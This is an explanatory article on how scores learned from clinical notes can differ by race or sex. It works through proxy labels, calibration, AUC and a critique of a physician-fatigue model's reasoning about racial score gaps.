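# Demographic bias in scores learned from clinical notes

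## Scores learned from clinical notes, and what it means for one to track race or sex

A clinical note is free text that a doctor, nurse or other member of the care team writes about a patient in the medical record. Researchers train statistical models to give each note a numerical score for something such as the patient's risk of death, the patient's distrust of the hospital or the doctor's tiredness. The score may be demographically biased if it is higher on average for notes about one racial group, sex or age group than for notes about another.

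Scores often differ between groups because the groups differ in what the model learned to predict. Gaps are more puzzling when the groups do not differ in this way. In *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023) trained a model to detect fatigue in emergency doctors' notes. It gave higher scores to notes about Black and Hispanic patients, even though their doctors had worked no more days than other patients' doctors. Such a gap could come from a fault in the model, from the way doctors write about these patients, or from the patients' illnesses. Arguing about which explanation is right requires distinguishing several quantities that people usually treat as one.

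### What the notes contain

Clinical notes vary widely in author, purpose and length. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed all the notes on adult patients in the Penn Medicine health system from 2015 to 2020, about 104 million. Physicians, nurses, therapists, social workers and front desk staff all wrote notes. Some notes are long accounts of a patient's history and physical examination, and others record a phone call or the follow-up to a test. The median note had 62 words, and the median physician's note had 294.

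Half of that text repeated something already in the same patient's record, and nearly half of the repeated text came from a note by a different author. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, used the record software's log to trace where each character came from in one intensive care unit's notes. In notes by residents (doctors in training), 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates and 16% was typed or dictated. For attending physicians (senior doctors), the shares were 17%, 57% and 26%. So a model that treats a note as a sample of its author's prose is mostly reading copied or template text. The fatigue study's notes date from 2010 to 2012 and probably contain less copying, since Steinkamp and colleagues found that the duplicated share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020.

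Software now drafts some clinical notes. An ambient AI scribe records the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign (*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*). In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 30% of physicians said they use AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The share of notes that AI generates can be much lower. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that about one note in twelve was AI-generated across a network of emergency departments between May 2024 and June 2025.

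Few hospitals share clinical notes, because they contain private details, so much of the research relies on one public collection. MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, holds de-identified records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The version described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) covers 38,597 adults who entered critical care between 2001 and 2012, and it includes progress notes as well as discharge summaries. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, adds emergency department patients and runs from 2008 to 2019. The accompanying notes, described in *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), consist only of 331,794 discharge summaries, which explain why a patient came in, what happened and what should follow, and 2.3 million radiology reports. Three underscores replace each name or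 other identifying detail. Anyone who completes a training course and signs a data use agreement can work with the files. Because so much research uses this collection, results from many separate studies can all depend on how clinicians at one Boston hospital write their notes.

### From text to a score

A model learns from notes, each paired with a training label. The label is a recorded quantity, such as whether the patient died or how many days the doctor had worked that week.

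The first step is to turn the text into numbers, which the field calls features. They can be as plain as the length of the note or the share of its words that express certainty, or they can be the long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a passage. The second step is to find a weight for each feature. In logistic regression, the simple method behind the fatigue score, the score for a note with features x₁, x₂ and so on is

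score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)),

which always lies between 0 and 1 and which one can read as the probability that the label is "yes". Fitting the model means finding the values of b and the w's that bring the scores in the training notes as close as possible to their labels. Neither race nor sex has to be among the x's for the scores to differ by race or sex.

The last step is to test the model on held-out notes, which were not used to fit it. A model with enough weights can memorise its training notes, so only its performance on new ones counts. Because text is so often copied between clinical notes, two notes about the same patient may share whole paragraphs, and training on one and testing on the other could overstate the model's performance. Hsu and colleagues therefore kept all of a patient's visits on the same side of the split between training and test notes.

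### The label and the thing it stands for

Hospital databases seldom have a column for pain, fatigue or mistrust. A researcher who wants to score one of these, the target concept, must train a model on a recorded substitute, called a proxy label. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, and add that labels reflect the testing, coding and administrative rules that produced them.

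Administrative needs mostly determine which information gets its own column in a patient's record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that hospitals collect much of their data to support insurance billing. On that view, the developers of a widely used care-management algorithm, the subject of a well-known 2019 study, had it predict patients' costs as a stand-in for illness because costs were the data the institutions had, not out of naivety.

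A proxy can depend on things other than the target concept, such as who gets access to care, who gets tested and who gets treated. When it does, a model can predict the proxy accurately while learning a distorted version of the clinical quantity, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains. The usual tests will not catch this, because they compare the score with the same proxy. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of St George's Medical School, where an admissions program trained on earlier admissions decisions learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Such a program looks accurate when it is checked against those earlier decisions.

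A proxy label may be a consequence of the target concept, as medical costs are partly a consequence of illness, or it may be a cause, as workload is of fatigue. Hsu and colleagues call workload "just one input" to a doctor's true fatigue, alongside sleep, a hard shift and life outside work. The word can confuse newcomers, since in machine learning an "input" normally means what the model reads. The fatigue model reads text, and workload is the label it learns to predict. "Operational input" is a safer name for a recorded cause of this sort. Such a cause is not the same as the concept. For example, a doctor on her first shift in a week may be tired from sleeping badly even though her workload has been almost nothing.

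### Three gaps

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients are in severe pain. Nobody has recorded pain reliably, so its analysts train a model to predict from the notes whether a patient received a strong painkiller, and they use the predicted probability as a pain score. The patients fall into two groups of equal size. All the figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (B minus A) |
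|---|---|---|---|
| Training label: received a strong painkiller | 30% | 30% | 0 points (label gap) |
| Score: average predicted probability | 27% | 33% | +6 points (score gap) |
| Target concept: was in severe pain | 45% | 40% | −5 points (concept gap) |

The label gap is the difference between the groups' average training labels, the score gap is the difference between their average scores, and the concept gap is the difference in the target concept itself. Here the prescriptions show no difference between the groups and the scores indicate more pain in group B, but group A is actually in more pain.

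The hospital can compute the first two rows but not the third, which is known here only because the example is made up. If the last row were 40% and 50%, so that group B really was in more pain, every number the analysts can see would stay the same. A score gap with no label gap is therefore compatible with a concept gap in either direction, or with none. Analysts need other evidence to argue for any one of these readings.

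### Calibration, AUC and regression coefficients

A score is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) explains in its glossary for clinicians that a model predicting a 30% risk is well calibrated if the event happens about 30% of the time. Calibration within groups requires this for each group separately, at every level of the score. For example, among patients with a score of 30%, about 30% of those in group A and about 30% of those in group B should have the label.

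If the score matches the rate of the label at every level within a group, the group's average score must equal its average label. When this is true of both groups, the score gap equals the label gap. The invented pain score has a score gap of 6 points and a label gap of zero, so it cannot be calibrated within groups. It is on average 3 points too high for group B and 3 points too low for group A. These errors cancel when the two groups are pooled, and the average score and average label are both 30%, so an analyst who never separated the groups could easily miss the problem.

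All of this concerns the label. A repaired score that averaged 30% in both groups could be perfectly calibrated for prescriptions, but it would still hide the difference in pain.

The most common measure of accuracy in this literature is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The fatigue model reached 60.1% on held-out notes. Given one note by a doctor coming off a heavy week and one by a doctor just back from days off, it would score the first higher about 60% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

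AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is poor at detecting gaps between groups. Adding 6 points to every score in group B doesn't change the order within that group, so its AUC stays the same. A model can have the same AUC for Black and White patients and still score one group higher across the whole range.

"Tracking race" can also mean that the score predicts race well, which is a stronger property than a score gap. Two groups can differ by 6 points on average while their scores overlap so much that nobody could guess a patient's group from the score. Coston proposes a test for the stronger property. It recalibrates a finished model's score separately for each outcome, then checks whether the score predicts the legitimate outcomes with less error than it predicts race or sex. In her admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. She treats not passing as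 inconclusive, because a sound model can fail the test.

Studies often report a gap as a regression coefficient "with controls". A regression of the score on race and other variables estimates how much the score differs between, say, Black and White patients who are alike on those other variables. Hsu and colleagues applied the same method to their label, the number of days a doctor had worked in the past week. They regressed it on the patient's race, with controls for the patient's age, sex and main complaint, the time of the visit and the individual doctor. The coefficient for Black patients was −0.0009, with a standard error of 0.017. This means that, across similar visits, the same doctor had worked an average of 0.0009 fewer days in the past week when seeing Black patients than when seeing White patients. The standard error gives a range of roughly 0.03 days either side of zero, so any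 real difference in workload was under an hour.

Such a coefficient can still include the effect of anything the controls leave out, such as how sick the patient was beyond the stated complaint, so it is not "the effect of race". Controls can also remove too much. If staff write down complaints differently for Black patients, holding the complaint fixed takes some of the difference in treatment out of the coefficient. With tens of thousands of notes, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so judging the size of a coefficient requires comparing it with something familiar, such as the difference between day and night shifts.

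### What recorded race can stand for

These regressions use recorded race, meaning the race or ethnicity in the medical record. Patients usually report it themselves by choosing from the record's categories. Hsu and colleagues coded patients as Black or Hispanic if they identified that way, and as White only if they named no other race or ethnicity.

That makes recorded race a fair guide to how patients identify themselves on a form, but a much rougher guide to ancestry, income, language or insurance. All of these may differ on average between the groups, and any of them might explain a gap. Adebamowo and colleagues warn that a race field can stay in a database unchanged while its meaning shifts between social, administrative and biological uses. The field also does not record the race that the doctor perceived. If doctors write differently about patients they see as Black, perceived race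 is the relevant variable, and random mismatches between it and the record will tend to make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

Sex has a similar problem. MIMIC-IV lists each patient's "administrative gender" (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). This is an administrative code, so it cannot show how much of a gap between men and women in the data comes from differences in their bodies and how much comes from differences in how staff treat them.

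## A physician fatigue score that ran higher for Black and Hispanic patients

Emergency doctors suit a study of fatigue because their schedules are uneven. They work shifts of 8 to 12 hours, often on several days in a row, and then have a few days off. A patient may see a doctor who is working a fifth shift that week or one just back from a break. Hsu and colleagues used this variation to train their model.

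The study appeared as a preprint in December 2023, and *Nature Communications* published a version of it in July 2025. The comparison of scores by race comes from the preprint. The University of Chicago's news article about the published version, *Can a Doctor’s Notes Reveal When They’re Tired?*, does not mention race.

### Sorting notes by the doctor's week

The data cover 129,228 consecutive visits to the emergency department of one urban academic hospital between 2010 and 2012. Sixty attending physicians wrote the notes on these 77,854 patients over 11,592 shifts. Half of the visits were by White patients, 22% by Black patients and 18% by Hispanic patients. Doctors wrote all but 32 of the notes on the day of the visit. A note written on a later day would reflect the doctor's state that day instead.

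Workload is the number of days a doctor worked in the seven-day window ending with the current shift. The median was three. For training, Hsu and colleagues used only notes from the two ends of the range. A "high-workload" note came from a doctor who had already worked at least four days in the window before the current shift (14.8% of visits), and a "low-workload" note came from a doctor on her first shift in seven days (19%). They built a set of 44,556 notes, half of each kind, and held back 11,772 for testing.

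They also balanced the set by the patient's main complaint, so that each complaint appeared equally often among high- and low-workload notes. Otherwise a model could have told the two groups apart by their complaints, for example if doctors saw more sprained ankles at the end of a long week. After balancing, a model given only the complaint had an AUC of 50.0%, which is no better than guessing.

The design depends on tired and rested doctors seeing similar patients. The patients could differ if the hospital gave doctors easier shifts after a heavy week, or if tired doctors picked simpler cases, which doctors in this department had some freedom to do. Hsu and colleagues found no significant differences in patients' age, sex or race between the two groups. Of 154 complaints, 10 differed at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about 8.

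The schedule therefore works as a rough natural experiment on workload, but not on race. It does not ensure that Black, Hispanic and White patients have similar medical conditions, so the evidence for the score gap between those groups is much weaker than the evidence linking the score to workload.

### What the model reads

The model's inputs are the patient's complaints and 27 summary measures of a note's text, rather than the words of the note. Hsu and colleagues chose summaries because a model given every word might learn accidental associations.

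The simple measures include the number of words, the share of medical terms, the share of very common words such as "the" and "is", and the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. Most of the others come from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary that psychologists use to sort words into categories such as anger, certainty and insight. For each category, the model gets the share of the note's words that belong to it.

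The measure with the most weight is perplexity, which describes how hard a text is to predict. A language model reads a note from left to right and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. If the note has N tokens and the model gave them the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = 2^(−(log₂p₁ + log₂p₂ + … + log₂p_N)/N).

If every token had a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options at each step. A text the model predicted perfectly would have a perplexity of 1. Hsu and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, after training it further on this hospital's notes. They used a small model because the notes could not leave the hospital's computers, which were not powerful enough for a larger one.

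Clinical notes are very predictable. Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text*, found that GPT-2 had a perplexity of about 30 on ordinary web text. After further training on notes from MIMIC, it had a perplexity of about 3 on other MIMIC notes, and the equivalent figure for stroke patients' notes at a London hospital was just under 10. They treat low perplexity as a sign of redundancy, but note that a repeated phrase can also confirm that a finding still holds. The notes in the fatigue study had an average log perplexity of 1.2. If that is a natural logarithm, the perplexity was about 3.3, close to the MIMIC figure. Differences in perplexity between these notes therefore reflect how far each one departs from very standard text.

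The fitted model gives higher scores to more predictable notes. Log perplexity, which is higher for less predictable notes, lowers the predicted log-odds by 0.27 for each standard deviation above average. The next largest weights are for certainty words (+0.16), the pronouns "I" and "me" (−0.14), very common words (+0.13) and insight words such as "think" and "believe" (−0.12). To explain the weight on perplexity, Hsu and colleagues suggest that a doctor may be seeing a patient generically if the note can be predicted from notes about other patients.

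The LIWC categories are harder to interpret because psychologists designed them for ordinary prose. The certainty category includes "clear" and the anger category includes "lying", but in an emergency note "clear" often describes the patient's lungs, and "lying" may only mean that the patient is on a stretcher. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, ran a later edition of the dictionary on intensive-care notes, and it counted the "lead" of an electrocardiogram as a word about cognitive effort. Part of the weight on certainty words may therefore reflect how much standard examination text a note contains, rather than the doctor's state of mind.

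### Does the score measure tiredness?

The preprint reports an AUC of 60.1% for the model, with a 95% confidence interval of 60.06% to 60.30%. That interval looks too narrow, because sampling error with 11,772 test notes should be about one point in either direction. Even with that wider margin, the result is well above chance. The individual features are very weak. The correlation between log perplexity and workload is −0.09, so perplexity accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Hsu and colleagues also showed 1,000 pairs of notes to Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot model, and asked which doctor seemed more fatigued. Its AUC was 53.5%.

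Some of the 60.1% may come from differences between doctors. All 60 doctors wrote notes in both the training and the test data, and the balancing was by complaint, not by doctor. If doctors who tend to work long runs of shifts also write formulaic notes, a model can do better than chance without detecting any change in a doctor over the week. A regression that controls for the individual doctor avoids this problem by comparing each doctor's notes with her other notes, and the score still predicted workload in that analysis.

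Hsu and colleagues did not want the model to predict workload perfectly, because workload is the same for every patient a doctor sees on a shift, so a perfect prediction would be no more informative than the rota. They reason that a heavy week and a bad night's sleep affect notes in the same way, by making the doctor tired. A model that learns how a heavy week changes notes would then also give a high score to a badly rested doctor on her first shift. That score would correctly indicate fatigue, even though it would count as an error against the workload label.

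They accept that the errors might also be ordinary errors, and they tested this by comparing the score with three signs of fatigue not used in training: whether the patient arrived between 1 and 6 a.m., when only the overnight doctor takes new patients; how much the doctor's shift start times had varied over the past week; and how many patients she had already seen that shift. All three rose with the score.

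| | Change as the score goes from 0 to 1 (standard error) | Change for one standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Days worked in the past week (the label) | +0.396 (0.087) | +0.04 days |
| Chance that the visit was overnight | +5.1 points (1.8) | +0.5 points |
| Variance of shift starting times, in hours squared | +5.5 (2.3) | +0.5 |
| Patients already seen on the shift | +1.15 (0.30) | +0.1 patients |

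The last column assumes that the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1, a figure inferred from the heart-attack results below. The associations are all tiny, but they are statistically significant because there were 34,175 notes. When two notes' scores differ by one standard deviation, the number of patients their doctors had already seen differs, on average, by about a tenth of a patient.

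The overnight check is also weaker evidence than the workload comparison. People who come to an emergency department at 3 a.m. may have different problems from those who come at noon, and a regression that tests the effect of time of day cannot also control for it. The slope between 1 and 6 a.m. was 1.79 with a standard error of 1.34, so the data are compatible with no increase, although the preprint describes scores as climbing during those hours. The number of patients already seen is better evidence, because that regression holds the time of day fixed.

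### Heart-attack tests

The most striking result in favour of the score concerns doctors' decisions about whether to test patients with chest pain for a blocked coronary artery. The test is either a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder, or a catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. Both are expensive, and catheterization can cause kidney failure and stroke.

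Hsu and colleagues measured decision quality by the yield of testing, a measure they took from *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019). The yield is the share of tested patients who turn out to have a blockage that doctors then treat with a stent or open-heart surgery. A low yield means that doctors are testing many patients who don't need it. Across 246,265 emergency visits at a large hospital, Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested 3% of patients, with a yield of 14.6%.

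In the fatigue study, 1,017 held-out visits led to a test. Among these, the yield of testing was 17.9% lower for each standard deviation increase in the fatigue score. This is a relative drop, so a yield of 14.6% would fall to about 12%. The drop was 19% in the published version, according to the University of Chicago's article. The number of days the doctor had worked showed no significant effect on yield. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the score captures a doctor's actual fatigue better than workload does.

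That conclusion depends heavily on a small sample. If the yield was near 14.6%, only about 150 of the tests were positive. The coefficient on the score was −0.267 with a standard error of 0.130, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a relative drop of about 1% to one of about 35%. The result for workload is just as imprecise. The study detected no effect of workload, but it could not rule out a yield 2.4 points lower for each extra day worked, which would be a large effect.

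A note reflects the patient as well as the doctor. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's risk model sorted tested patients into ten groups, and the yield ranged from 1% in the lowest-risk group to 55% in the highest. If low-risk patients tend to have vague, ordinary symptoms, which doctors record in stock phrases, their notes would get high fatigue scores and their tests would have a low yield, even if every doctor had slept well. The regression controls for complaint, age, sex and race, but these leave much of that variation in risk unaccounted for. So the score does seem to contain information about the yield of testing, but that information could be about the patient.

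### The two regressions side by side

Hsu and colleagues ran the workload regression described earlier on the held-out visits, and then repeated it with the fatigue score as the outcome.

| Patient characteristic | Days worked in past week | Fatigue score |
|---|---|---|
| Black (compared with White) | −0.0009 | +0.0112 |
| Hispanic (compared with White) | −0.0125 | +0.0192 |
| Other race or ethnicity (compared with White) | −0.0213 | +0.0086 |
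| Female (compared with male) | +0.0041 | −0.0030 |
| Age, per year | +0.0006 | −0.0003 |

None of the figures in the workload column is statistically significant, and the largest is about a fiftieth of a day, but every figure in the score column is significant. The label gap is therefore close to zero for race and sex, while the score gap is not. The score also falls with age. A note about a 65-year-old would score about 0.012 lower than a similar note about a 25-year-old, roughly the same as the gap between Black and White patients. The gap between women and men is about a quarter of that.

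The abstract says that notes about Black and Hispanic patients have "12% and 21% higher predicted fatigue". These cannot be percentages of the average score. Half of the training notes were high-workload, so scores should average somewhere near 0.5, and gaps of 0.0112 and 0.0192 would be about 2% and 4% of that. They are more likely to be shares of a standard deviation. The preprint does not state this, but the arithmetic fits:

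- For Black patients, 0.0112 is 12% of 0.093.
- For Hispanic patients, 0.0192 is 21% of 0.091.
- The heart-attack result gives a separate estimate. A relative drop of 17.9% from a yield of 14.6% is 2.6 percentage points, and at 0.267 per unit of score, this corresponds to a change in the score of 0.098.

The standard deviation is between 0.09 and 0.10 in all three calculations. If that is right, the score gap is about an eighth of a standard deviation for Black patients and a fifth for Hispanic patients. If the scores also follow a bell curve, a note about a Hispanic patient would score higher than a similar note about a White patient about 56% of the time, and a note about a Black patient would do so about 53% of the time, which is too close to even to guess a single patient's race from the score.

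Hsu and colleagues compared the gaps with the effect of the overnight shift in a regression that included both. An overnight visit added 0.0052 to the score. The gap was 0.0119 for Black patients, more than twice as large, and 0.0202 for Hispanic patients, almost four times as large. But the overnight effect is itself small, only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and it averages over the whole night.

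It is more useful to compare these gaps with the difference the model was trained to detect. Again assuming bell curves, an AUC of 60.1% corresponds to a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations between notes from the heaviest weeks and notes from the lightest. The gap for Black patients is about a third of that, and the gap for Hispanic patients is more than half. These comparisons are rough because the AUC involves no controls, but they suggest that the gaps are small in absolute terms and large relative to the weak signal the model was built to detect.

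A language barrier during the visit cannot explain most of the gap between Hispanic and White patients. A doctor who takes a history through an interpreter, or in halting Spanish, might write a shorter and more standard note. To test this explanation, Hsu and colleagues split Hispanic patients by their reported primary language. Compared with White patients, the score was 0.0192 higher for English speakers and 0.0211 higher for Spanish speakers. The difference between the two is within the margin of error.

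### Which features produce the gap?

The score is a weighted sum of known features, so it should be easy to find out which of them differ by race. According to the preprint's appendix, its table lists each feature's correlation with workload, with the yield of testing and with whether the patient was non-White, but the table contains only the correlations with workload. Readers therefore cannot tell whether notes about Black and Hispanic patients score higher because they are more predictable, because they contain fewer insight words or for some other reason.

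Markowitz's study is a partial substitute. It covered 1.85 million MIMIC notes by doctors, nurses and other staff, and controlled for the diagnosis and the writer. Positive emotion words made up 2.12% of the words in notes about Black patients and 2.15% in notes about White patients, while negative emotion words made up 1.39% and 1.42%. Both categories have negative weights in the fatigue model, so these differences would push scores for Black patients slightly upward, but each difference is about three words in ten thousand. Both shares were the same in notes about Hispanic and White patients, even though the gap in fatigue scores is larger for Hispanic patients than for Black patients.

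Markowitz reads the differences as signs of bias. However, the dictionary counts "pain" as a negative emotion word, and it appeared in 20% of notes about Black patients and 23% of notes about White patients. Some of the difference in "emotion" may be a difference in how often staff recorded pain, which could reflect either bias or the patients' conditions. Markowitz did not measure perplexity, which has the most weight in the fatigue model and is therefore the most obvious candidate to explain the higher scores for Black and Hispanic patients.

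### Less engagement, or different patients?

Literal tiredness is unlikely to explain the gap, because a doctor at the same time of day and after the same number of shifts does not become more tired because of a patient's race or ethnicity. Hsu and colleagues use "fatigue" as shorthand for a wider set of states that includes reduced attention and engagement. They interpret the gap as a sign that doctors engage less with some patients and so write notes that resemble those of a tired doctor. They call this an implicit form of inequality that human readers would probably miss, unlike the openly negative wording that earlier studies had found in notes about non-White patients. They support this interpretation with a formal argument, which assumes that a patient's characteristics can affect the score only through the doctor's state.

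Studies of how staff use medical records give this reading mixed support. *Differences in Health Professionals’ Engagement With Electronic Health Records* (2023) covered 243,216 adults in two academic medical centers and found that staff engaged less with the records of minority patients than with those of White patients. Those patients were hospitalized, though, and ward care differs from a single emergency visit. *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter* (2024), whose setting is closer to that of the fatigue study, measured how long 79 emergency physicians spent in the record during 35,187 visits. They spent about five seconds less on Black patients and four seconds less on Hispanic patients than on White patients, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. This counts against the simplest version of the reading, in which doctors rush the notes of Black and Hispanic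 patients. It doesn't refute the idea of lower engagement, because a doctor can spend equal time on two patients and think harder about one.

The main alternative explanation is that the patients had different medical problems. The regressions control for the patient's complaint, but complaints are coarse categories. "Abdominal pain" alone covers more than a quarter of the visits in the data, and its causes range from constipation to a burst appendix. If Black and Hispanic patients with abdominal pain more often had routine conditions, their notes would be more routine too.

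*Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence that patients with the same complaint differ by race in other ways. In 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments, front-desk staff tended to rate Black and Hispanic patients as less urgent than White patients. Doctors nevertheless evaluated them more intensely than White patients with the same main symptoms, as measured by the units of work that determine doctors' pay. The lower urgency ratings fit the idea that these patients had more routine problems, unless the ratings were themselves biased. The more intense evaluations fit poorly with the idea that doctors give them less attention.

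Patients also differ in how much medical history they bring. Someone with three chronic diseases and two past operations gives the doctor many specific things to write down, which makes the note harder to predict. This would explain why the score falls with age, since older patients usually have longer histories, and it seems a more natural explanation than doctors engaging more closely with older patients. If so, the score responds to the content of a patient's history, which could also differ between racial groups. For example, patients who get most of their care elsewhere might arrive with less detailed records. The regressions do not control for chronic illnesses or earlier visits.

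Software can also fill in whole sections of an emergency note with template text, which is highly predictable. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency residents through 180 visits and compared what the residents did with what they wrote. The typical note recorded questions about 14 body systems, but recordings of the visits showed that doctor and patient had discussed about 5. Observers could confirm only 38.5% of the systems that residents wrote they had asked about, and 53.2% of those they wrote they had examined.

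Unconfirmed entries were more common for examinations less relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary problems, observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, but 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. So the amount of stock text in a note probably depends on the kind of case as well as on the doctor's diligence. Berdahl and colleagues found almost the same accuracy in visits conducted in Spanish as in English, but only 36 visits were in Spanish, and they did not compare patients by race.

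Hsu and colleagues removed the software-generated text at the beginning and end of each note, but this would not remove stock phrases in the middle. Their experiment with machine-written text shows how strongly such phrases could affect the score. They used their version of GPT-2 to write the history section of 1,471 notes, and the results scored as more fatigued than the doctors' originals, by 17% according to the abstract and by 74% according to the body of the preprint. They present this as a warning about using AI to write notes, but they measured perplexity with the same model, so its own output was almost bound to look predictable.

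A note full of stock phrases can come from a distracted doctor or from an attentive one with an ordinary case. Hsu and colleagues had only the finished notes, which do not show whether the doctor typed a phrase or the software supplied it.

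## Why a score can track race when its training label does not

Hsu and colleagues support their interpretation of the racial gap with a small mathematical model of how notes vary. If their argument were correct, the finished notes would be enough to establish the source of the gap, because a racial gap in the score without one in the label would have to come from the doctor. But the argument contains a mistake that is easy to make with any score learned from text.

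### The argument for fatigue

The model has two equations. In the first, a doctor's fatigue is her workload plus a set of "shocks", such as a bad night's sleep or a hard shift, that are unrelated to workload:

fatigue = workload + shocks

In the second, the text of a note depends on the doctor's fatigue and on the patient:

text = fatigue + patient traits

"Text" here is a single number, such as how predictable the note is.

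The best prediction of workload from a note is the average workload among all notes with the same text. Hsu and colleagues rewrite this as the average workload given workload, the shocks and the patient traits. They then drop the patient traits because tired and rested doctors see similar patients, which makes workload independent of those traits. They conclude that if scores differ by race and workload does not, this "can only be because of correlations" between race and the shocks. That would mean doctors are in a more fatigue-like state when they see Black or Hispanic patients.

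They also give a formal proof for a simple case, but its equation for the text leaves out patient traits altogether. The text is just a constant times workload plus shocks, and regressing workload on it gives

score = (workload + shocks) × Var(workload) / (Var(workload) + Var(shocks)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The score is then a scaled-down copy of fatigue. That follows from the assumption that nothing except fatigue affects the text, so the proof cannot show that patient traits drop out.

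### Why patient traits stay in the score

The faulty step is the rewriting. A model given workload, shocks and patient traits as three separate numbers could predict workload perfectly by using only the first, but the fatigue model is given only their sum.

Suppose someone rolls a red die and a blue die and announces only the total. The best guess for the red die is half the total. The two dice are independent, but every extra point on the blue die raises the guess for the red die by half a point. If the blue die is loaded towards sixes in one room and fair in another, guessing half the total gives higher guesses for the red die in the first room, on average, even though the red dice are fair in both. Workload corresponds to the red die, and patient traits are part of what the blue die represents.

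Anything that changes the text of a note can change its score. In a linear model, the gap between two groups in log-odds is the sum over all features of each feature's weight times the difference between the groups in that feature. In the fatigue model, log perplexity has a weight of −0.271 per standard deviation on the log-odds scale, and near the middle of the range the score moves by about a quarter of any change in log-odds. For perplexity alone to produce the score gaps, log perplexity would have to be about 0.17 standard deviations lower in notes about Black patients than in similar notes about White patients, and about 0.28 lower in notes about Hispanic patients. Modest differences in how routine the cases were, or in how much template text the notes contained, might be enough to lower perplexity by that much.

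The same problem weakens the evidence from heart tests. In Hsu and colleagues' own model, patient traits affect both the text and the outcomes, so the score could correlate with the yield of testing even if fatigue played no part.

### A worked example

Let Y be the doctor's workload and D the shocks, each with a variance of 1. Random variation in writing adds noise with a variance of 2. R is 1 for half of the patients and 0 for the other half, and all of these are independent of one another. Patients with R = 1 have notes that run half a point higher, perhaps because they more often have routine conditions that doctors describe in stock phrases:

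text = Y + D + noise + 0.5R

The term 0.5R has a variance of 0.0625, so the variance of the text is 1 + 1 + 2 + 0.0625 = 4.0625. The best linear weight for predicting Y is the covariance of Y with the text divided by the variance of the text, which is 1/4.0625, or about 0.246. The text averages 0.5 higher when R = 1, so the score averages 0.246 × 0.5 ≈ 0.12 higher, even though the label gap is zero and doctors are equally fatigued with both groups.

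Suppose instead that the patients' conditions are alike and doctors are half a point more fatigued when they see patients with R = 1. The term 0.5R then belongs to D. The sum is the same, so the workloads, texts and scores have the same distributions as before.

| | Patients differ | Doctors are more fatigued |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Y + D | Y + D + 0.5R |
| Text | fatigue + noise + 0.5R | fatigue + noise |
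| Label gap | 0 | 0 |
| Score gap | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Concept gap | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score gap if the model also reads R | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who has only the labels, texts and groups cannot tell which column is true, even with more notes of the same kind.

Real notes have many features, so the fatigue explanation can be partly tested. Hsu and colleagues assume that fatigue changes notes in the same way whatever causes it. If so, and if the racial gap comes only from fatigue, race should shift the features in the same proportions as workload does. Perplexity, insight words and first-person pronouns all fall with workload (correlations of −0.092, −0.090 and −0.070), while certainty words rise (0.075). If notes about Black patients were more predictable than notes about White patients but had the same shares of insight and certainty words, the gap would be hard to explain by fatigue alone. A matching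 pattern would support the fatigue explanation, though a difference between patients could produce the same pattern. The test requires each feature's correlation with race, which the preprint's table leaves out.

The broader claim that the score measures fatigue better than workload does can still be true despite the mistake. If workload affects the text only through fatigue, the score is the better measure whenever workload's share of the variation in fatigue is smaller than the correlation between the score and workload. An AUC of 60.1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, assuming normal distributions. So the claim holds if workload accounts for less than about 18% of the variation in fatigue, which is plausible because many other things can make a doctor tired. Even then, the score could be wrong about the difference between two groups of patients.

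### What happens when the model reads race

Suppose the model in the example receives R as an input as well as the text. The best prediction becomes 0.25 × text − 0.125R. The text is still half a point higher when R = 1, which adds 0.125 to the score, but the second term subtracts the same amount, so the score gap is now zero.

This follows from a general rule called iterated expectations. The average, within a group, of the best predictions that use the group is the group's average label:

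E[ E(Y | text, R) | R ] = E(Y | R)

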